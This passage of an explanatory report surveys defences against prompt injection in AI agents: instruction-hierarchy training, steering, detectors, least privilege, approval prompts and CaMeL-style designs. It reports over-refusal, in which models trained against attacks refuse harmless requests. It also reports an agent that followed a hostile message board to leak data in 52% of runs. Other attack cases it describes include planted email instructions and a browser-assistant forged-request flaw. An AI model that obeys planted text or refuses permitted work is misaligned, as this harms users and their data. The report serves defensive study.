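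These exercises look nothing like ordinary work, but they helped on four benchmarks with realistic conflicts, including those of Zhang and colleagues and McCauley and colleagues. Conflict resistance, which is a model's score with a conflict divided by its score on the same task without one, rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. Average performance without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 points for Gemma.

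Adding the new examples to part of HieraSuite raised resistance by 18.0 and 10.5 points compared with using that part alone. Some of this gain may come from more data, since the combined set had 15,850 examples instead of 6,306. Chen and colleagues didn't test attacks adapted to the trained models.

Message order is another possible problem. The system message comes before the user's in every training example, so a model could do well by learning to obey whichever message comes first. That shortcut would also help when a tool result conflicts with the user's request, because the result normally arrives after the request. Wang and colleagues found this kind of shortcut when they trained Llama 3 8B.

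### Marking the source of every token

A role tag marks only the start of a message, so the model has to carry that information forward to every token in the message. Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that models do this poorly. Some researchers have therefore changed the model so that each token has its own label.

The first layer of a model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Instructional segment embeddings, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, add a second learned list that depends on the token's role. If $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the ordinary embedding of token $t$ and $\mathbf{s}_{r}$ is the list for role $r$, the rest of the model receives $\mathbf{e}_t + \mathbf{s}_{r}$. The same word then has different embeddings in a system message and in an email. The SecAlign researchers couldn't compare their own method with this one because Wu and colleagues' method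 had no official code at the time.

ASIDE, the architecture that Zverev describes, rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead. The rotation takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair $(a, b)$ through an angle $\theta$:

$$(a, b) \mapsto (a\cos\theta - b\sin\theta,\; a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta)$$

At 90 degrees this gives $(-b, a)$, so the two versions of a word have the same length but point in perpendicular directions. Zverev trained Qwen3-8B with eight angles between 22.5 and 180 degrees. Separation was best at 90 degrees, with a score of 71.4%, which means the model still answered 28.6% of the extra requests it should have treated as data.

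An attacker can't forge these labels by writing text, because the application sets them separately. But they are only a signal, and training determines how much the model relies on them. The application has to label the text correctly. An email service can mark every email as data, but if a recruiter pastes a CV into the chat, the software may label a line the candidate hid in it as an instruction. Using these labels also requires changing the model's code and retraining it, which a company that rents a model can't do.

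### Steering a model while it runs

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, change the computation without retraining. Each layer of a model splits its attention among several heads. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight a head gives to token $t$ and $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the information the token supplies, their method, V-Steer, replaces the head's output with

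$$\mathbf{o} = \sum_t \alpha_t\, m_t\, \mathbf{v}_t$$

By default, $m_t$ is 3.5 for the higher-ranked instruction, 0.25 for the lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with it and 1 for everything else. V-Steer makes this change only in heads where the lower-ranked instruction contributes more to the first token of the answer. Changing every head worked slightly better on average but made the output collapse into repetition 14 times as often.

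On Geng and colleagues' set of conflicting instructions, three models followed the system message's constraint in 4% to 18% of cases without steering and 70% to 92% with it. Adding a line to the system message saying that the model must always follow the constraint raised the rate to at most 32%. On Zhang and colleagues' wider set of conflicts, steering raised Qwen2.5 32B's score from 42.8 to 63.8, close to the 65.2 of a model trained on HieraSuite.

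Steering barely slowed the model down, but it can make the model less capable. It works best when the software finds the two conflicting instructions in the prompt. A simpler version strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, which usually contains the task. That version lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 66.1% to 57.6%. When the user message was weakened by only a quarter, the score fell only to 64.2%, and compliance on one set of conflicting instructions still rose from 6.8% to 60.6%.

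An email assistant would face a similar trade-off. It can't identify the hostile sentence in advance, and weakening the influence of every email could make its summaries worse. Zeng and colleagues tested conflicts in fixed benchmarks, so their results don't show what an attacker who knew about the steering could do.

### Training against GPT-Red

OpenAI has used successively stronger automated attackers to train every production model since GPT-5.3. The attacker for GPT-5.6 was GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report how resistance changed. Sol is the largest of the three versions of GPT-5.6. The table shows attack success rates, so lower is better.

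| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks through connected apps | 35.1% | 0.0% | test retired |
| Stronger attacks through search and function calls | 57.7% | 9.0% | test retired |
| GPT-Red, direct injection | not given | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect injection | not given | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | not given | 27.0% | 8.5% |

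GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 75 times as often against indirect attempts as against direct ones. The two tests use different scenarios, so the ratio doesn't measure how much harder indirect attacks are to resist. But the indirect rate matters more for an email assistant, so the 0.05% direct rate is a poor measure of its risk. If an attack as effective as GPT-Red's average attempt reached a thousand email assistants, about 38 would follow it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives similar indirect rates for the two smaller versions, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

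Imitated reasoning succeeded as an attack more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the 10% upper limit is still far above Sol's 0.05% average for direct attacks. An average over many kinds of attack can therefore hide one that works much more often.

Astra continues the same training, and its indirect failure rate on GPT-Red's attacks was about 18 times lower than Sol's. On Gray Swan's benchmark, whose attacks come from people outside OpenAI, it was about three times lower, or 3.5 times lower per single attempt if we roughly assume that all scenarios are equally vulnerable. The improvement therefore extends beyond OpenAI's own attacker, but seems smaller against outside attacks. Astra also ran with its safeguards on in Gray Swan's test, so training may not account for the whole difference.

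### Over-refusal and lost usefulness

A model can resist injections by refusing anything that looks suspicious. Wallace and colleagues' model followed most harmless instructions nearly as well as before, but it did worse on two tests. One consisted of innocent questions about the system message, such as whether the model had a browser, and the other consisted of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

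IH-Challenge includes tasks meant to prevent this. For example, the system message might say that a password is not confidential, and the attacker rewords a harmless request for the password to make it look forbidden. The model fails if it refuses. Guo and colleagues also trained a version of the model without these tasks.

| Training tasks | Resists conflicts | Complies when there is no conflict | Helpful on safety-sensitive requests |
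|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without the tasks against over-refusal | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

The second model would be the better choice if resistance were all that mattered. The preference scores above show that even the first became somewhat less preferred in ordinary chat. OpenAI says its tests of GPT-5.6 found no loss of normal abilities and no sign that the gains came from refusing legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures.

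The target answers can also teach a model to leave out instructions it should report. When Wallace and colleagues planted instructions in web results, they trained the model to answer as if the instructions weren't there. SecAlign's preferred answers leave out the injected text too. When writing a summary, a model trained this way might omit a colleague's request to approve a contract, the kind of omission that Hermon and colleagues warn about. The goal-goal exercises avoid this particular problem because the model has to process the other instruction as text to answer correctly.

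Sometimes the user wants the model to follow instructions in a file. One of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks is to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions. A model that never obeys instructions in tool output would fail this task, even though the user has authorised it to follow them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their model never follows instructions it finds while browsing, and list this as something to refine.

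Low attack success can also mean that a model can't do much at all. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), an undefended 8B Llama model had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo, but it completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks. In the task with the landlord's notice, it failed to call the tool that opens files and instead said that the rent would go up by 100.

### Separation or wider coverage?

Training could reduce successful injections by teaching the model to check where an instruction came from, or by teaching it to recognise more kinds of attack. Recognising attacks would resemble the memorisation that Ye and colleagues suspect, though a model trained on millions of varied attacks could recognise many new ones too.

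One of OpenAI's tests suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's training left large gaps. The agent had to do a browsing task without an internet connection, but it could reach a simulated message board where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve access it shouldn't. Nobody had asked it to use the board, yet it followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs. That isn't a typical rate, because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, but a model that reliably gave outside text no authority should have done much better. Astra never followed the instructions, but that result can't show whether it had learned a general rule or had been trained on more situations.

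A better test would give a model the same instruction from two sources, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. Suppose two models get these results.

| Model | Follows the instruction from the user | Follows it from tool output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 3% |
| B | 5% | 3% |

An ordinary injection test covers only the last column, so both models would get the same score. Model A responds to the source of the instruction, while model B rejects the instruction wherever it comes from. The instructions should be harmless and unlike known attacks, so that the model has no other reason to reject them. The tester should also vary the style of the text and put the tool output before the user's request in some runs, because otherwise a model that relies on style or order could look like model A.

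None of the training studies above ran this full test. Guo and colleagues came closest, with versions of a password game in which the higher-ranked instruction allowed what the user asked. The trained model complied 90% of the time, about the same as the 91% before training, so its responses depended on the higher-ranked instruction and it wasn't just refusing whenever a password came up. But the test varied only what the higher-ranked source allowed and kept the source of the request the same.

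The goal-goal results are the hardest to explain as recognition of known attacks, because the training examples contained no attacks. They suggest that models can learn something general about treating one instruction as data for another, at least in fixed tests. The published results for GPT-5.6 and Astra could also reflect training on a wider range of attacks. OpenAI already tests Astra's resistance to jailbreaks partly with an attacker not used in training. Doing the same for indirect injections, and comparing how the models treat tool output and user messages, would show more clearly what they have learned.

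## What can the software around the model prevent?

When the email assistant's model writes a call to "mark as read", the application decides whether to run it. Ordinary software can therefore limit the harm even after an injection has succeeded. It can screen what the model reads, withhold tools, check each action against a rule or ask the user to approve it.

### Detectors and the problem of rare attacks

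A detector is a program, usually another model, that screens text before the main model reads it or checks the output before the application acts on it. It can miss an attack or raise a false alarm on harmless text. When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make nearly all the alarms false.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless emails. A million emails then include 100 injections, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 harmless emails, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. In general, if $r$ is the share of emails with an injection, $t$ the share of injections caught and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

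$$P(\text{injection} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{rt}{rt + (1-r)f}$$

For half its alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless emails. Injections may be even rarer in practice, since Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight in a million web pages. However, a person targeted by attackers would see more.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. Deleting every flagged email would lose nearly 10,000 genuine ones, whereas withholding some tools while the model reads a flagged email would do much less harm.

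Some detectors badly disrupt ordinary work. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested several on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often depend on information or instructions in emails and files. With the filters ProtectAI or PIGuard, agents completed at most about 15% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 46.7% for GPT-4o mini without a defence. A third filter, PromptGuard2, left agents able to work but let through more than 46% of attacks in some tests.

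### Confidence as an alarm

A program that uses a model to sort text into categories can also get a probability for each category. If planted text has changed the answer, the model might be less confident in it. Yao, Zhou and colleagues tested this signal on three language models and two decision models in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (November 2026). They added notes naming a wrong topic to news articles, and counted a hijack whenever the model gave that topic.

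The researchers tested an alarm for low-confidence answers, with a threshold set so that about 5% of clean articles would trigger it. On the three language models, it missed 36% to 73% of the hijacks caused by a plain note, even though low confidence separated hijacked answers from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. Confidence is close to 100% on most clean articles, so an alarm that rarely goes off on them can catch only answers with very low confidence. In one example, the threshold was at most 0.72, and a hijacked answer with a probability of 0.73 passed.

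When the note also claimed that its label was certain, the alarm missed 95% to 100% of hijacks on the same models. The attacker didn't need to query the model or know the threshold.

A second language model was no help as a check, because it chose the same wrong topic 99% to 100% of the time. The decision model Jev chose that topic only 10% to 12% of the time, so a different kind of model may make a better check. However, Jev disagreed with one of the language models on 6% of clean articles, which exceeded the allowance for false alarms. Rules in the system message that marked the article as data worked better than any of these alarms, and only 1% to 3% of the attacks still succeeded.

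### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. To list urgent messages, the email assistant needs to read the inbox but not change it. If the application withholds "mark as read" until the user asks for it, the assistant has no tool for carrying out the planted instruction.

David C recommends that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, a rule that came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a marketing company can't mark messages as read in a customer's inbox, so a model reading an email from the company shouldn't be able to either.

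Restricting a model's tools works less well when a task needs a powerful one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can only find and move files. An injection could still make it move private files to a public drive.

### Asking the user first

An application can also ask the user to approve consequential actions, such as sending or deleting an email, but this check depends on the user's attention. Willison (2025) warns in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that people who are constantly asked for approval start saying yes to everything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that reviewing an email is harder through a voice interface than on a screen, and that even a careful user could miss data hidden in a message.

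An application that asks for approval less often can let harmful actions through. For example, it might not require approval for emails to colleagues, since they keep information inside the company. But an injection could make the assistant email a colleague asking them to approve something dangerous.

The essay on Schneier's site suggests that an agent can have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. It favours narrow agents that pass anything unusual to a person, as a drive-through worker would call a manager.

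A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, shows how much approval can matter. The security company Manifold Security found that another browser extension could pose as the user and start one of the assistant's built-in tasks, which could make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. The attack used a forged request instead of injected text, but like prompt injection, it exploited a confused deputy. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, but critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking", because the assistant then read the data without giving the user a chance to notice.

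### Separating data, outside text and communication

An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. An injection in the content can then make the agent send the data to the attacker. The attack that PromptArmor demonstrated on Claude Cowork depended on all three. Without a way to send files out, the assistant could still have been misled, but it could not have leaked the confidential files.

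Meta's "Rule of Two" turns this into a design rule. Poireault reports that, under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in a session without human approval. Fogel, the OWASP contributor, called both ideas useful but incomplete, because attacks can work with only two of the properties present. The marketing email, for example, hides an important message from its reader without sending any data out, so blocking outside communication wouldn't stop it.

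### How CaMeL works

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, which separates planning from reading. It builds on a design Willison published in 2023, in which one model has tools but never sees outside text, and another reads outside text but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan and tracks where each value came from.

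If the user asks which of today's messages are urgent, the planning model might write a program like this simplified one:

```
urgent = []
for message in read_inbox("today"):
    if ask_reader("Is this urgent? Yes or no.", message) == "yes":
        urgent.append(message.subject)
show_user(urgent)
```

The system then works as follows.

1. The planner writes the program from the user's request and a description of the tools, before anything opens the inbox.
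2. The interpreter fetches the messages and labels each one with its source and the people allowed to read it.
3. For each message, the interpreter calls the reading model, which can only answer yes or no.
4. The interpreter shows the user the subject lines of the urgent messages. The planner never sees them.

The marketing email still reaches the reading model and may fool it. But the program never calls "mark as read", and nothing in the email can add that call, because the interpreter takes instructions only from the program. A parameterised query protects a database in a similar way. This protection also covers untested attacks, provided the interpreter works correctly.

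The labels matter when outside text supplies a value that an action needs. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a report, and Bob's address is in an email. An injection could make the reading model return the attacker's address instead, which was a weakness in Willison's original design. CaMeL's interpreter labels the address as coming from an email, so a policy can require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to an unknown address. A policy can also stop a confidential report from going to anyone who isn't permitted to read it. Somebody has to write and maintain each policy, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes as a short function that receives the tool call, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

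### Security and cost in tests

According to Willison, the CaMeL researchers wrote that their system "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a later test by outside researchers on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the rival defence that the paper proposes, completed 59, but a small share of the attacks on it succeeded. The outside researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison, so CaMeL might do better in its original set-up.

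In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which a main agent delegates work to several specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. Multi-CaMeL is their modified design for groups of agents.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
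| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In all the successful attacks in the third column, one agent included text from a website in its request to another agent, whose planner then treated that text as a trusted instruction. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and outside data separately, and its interpreter enforces the separation.

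GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test shows no security benefit from adding CaMeL. But the attacks weren't adapted to the model, and CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on which attacks the model has learned to resist.

Task completion fell less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. All these tests ran without security policies, which would probably have blocked some legitimate actions too. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

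Some tasks don't suit advance planning. In AgentDyn, one user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from John about updating some code, so the agent can't plan the steps before reading the email. CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks in Ma and colleagues' tests.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar problem, because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer the agent into a harmful branch by misleading the model that looked at the screen, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

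Copying only part of CaMeL's design may not help. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-based check on agents that run shell commands and found no measurable drop in successful attacks.

### What CaMeL doesn't protect

CaMeL controls actions, but it can't ensure that the reading model's answers are correct. In the program above, the reading model gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each message, so a hostile email can only get itself misclassified. If the program gave the reading model the whole inbox and asked for a summary, the marketing email could make the model leave out the important message. The user would then miss that message, just as if the assistant had marked it as read, even though the program hadn't broken any policy.

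It also does not protect against injections in the user's own request. If the recruiter pastes a CV into the chat, the planner reads the candidate's hidden line as part of a trusted request.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger consequential actions. They describe six ways to build applications that follow this principle. Each makes the application less flexible, which may be acceptable if its purpose is narrow. The table applies them to the email assistant.

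| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu, such as "show unread messages", and never sees the results | It can't judge which messages are urgent |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any email | An email can change what goes into those calls, such as the text of a reply |
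| Map-reduce | A separate model labels each message, and software combines the labels | A message can get itself the wrong label |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the emails, and the planner handles its answers without seeing them | The answers can be false |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | The values in the program can be false |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | This helps against injections in the request, not in emails |

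An application can combine these patterns. The program for urgent messages, for example, uses code, a separate reading model and one answer per message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the planning patterns would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because outside text should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes.

### Later designs that cost less

Ma and colleagues' defence, ROPE, lets the agent read outside text and choose its steps as it goes. Before the task starts, a separate model reads the user's request and decides where each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, may come from. Permitted sources can include the request itself, an authenticated sender the user named, and protected account records. When the agent tries to act, ordinary software checks that the value appears in a permitted source.

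With ROPE, GPT-4o mini completed 36.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence. Attacks on the defended model succeeded 0.3% of the time, and hardly more often when an automated search adapted them to the defence.

Across all the tests with fixed attacks, 51 attacks succeeded. In 23 of these, the harm was in the agent's reply, which recommended a hotel the attacker was promoting. In another 21, the agent put harmful content in an otherwise permitted action, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. The other seven involved values that the user had let outside text determine.

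ROPE also blocked some legitimate actions. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, but the account number appeared only in the bill. An attacker could have changed that number, so ROPE blocked the payment. A digitally signed bill could solve this if the platform verified the signature and passed the result to ROPE.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, improves CaMeL by checking the planner's whole program before any tool runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, CaMeLoT can reject a program that lacks the approval step and send it back to the planner for repair. This catches such problems before a long task starts rather than halfway through, but it doesn't help with tasks that nobody can plan in advance.

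To address gaps in how CaMeL tracks data, Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with computer-checked security proofs. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

### Official guidance

In the NCSC's December 2025 article, David C advises developers to rely mainly on safeguards that restrict what the system can do and don't use a language model. Developers should assume that an injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Training the model and marking outside text can make attacks harder, but blocking known phrases is a weak defence because attackers can reword them endlessly. David C also tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

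OWASP ranks prompt injection first, but Fogel's June 2026 talk on what to do about it gives one contributor's view, not OWASP policy. Fogel called for limits on what a compromised agent can do, such as login credentials that expire quickly and systems that stop an agent automatically. Fogel also warned that familiar controls can fail. In some attacks, a list of approved commands made the attacker's job easier because it already included the commands the attacker needed.

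Both recommend monitoring. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right. Rule-based blocking software records such failures automatically, but many will be false alarms. When Ma and colleagues tested ROPE without any attacks, it blocked at least one action in 96 of the 215 tasks that failed.
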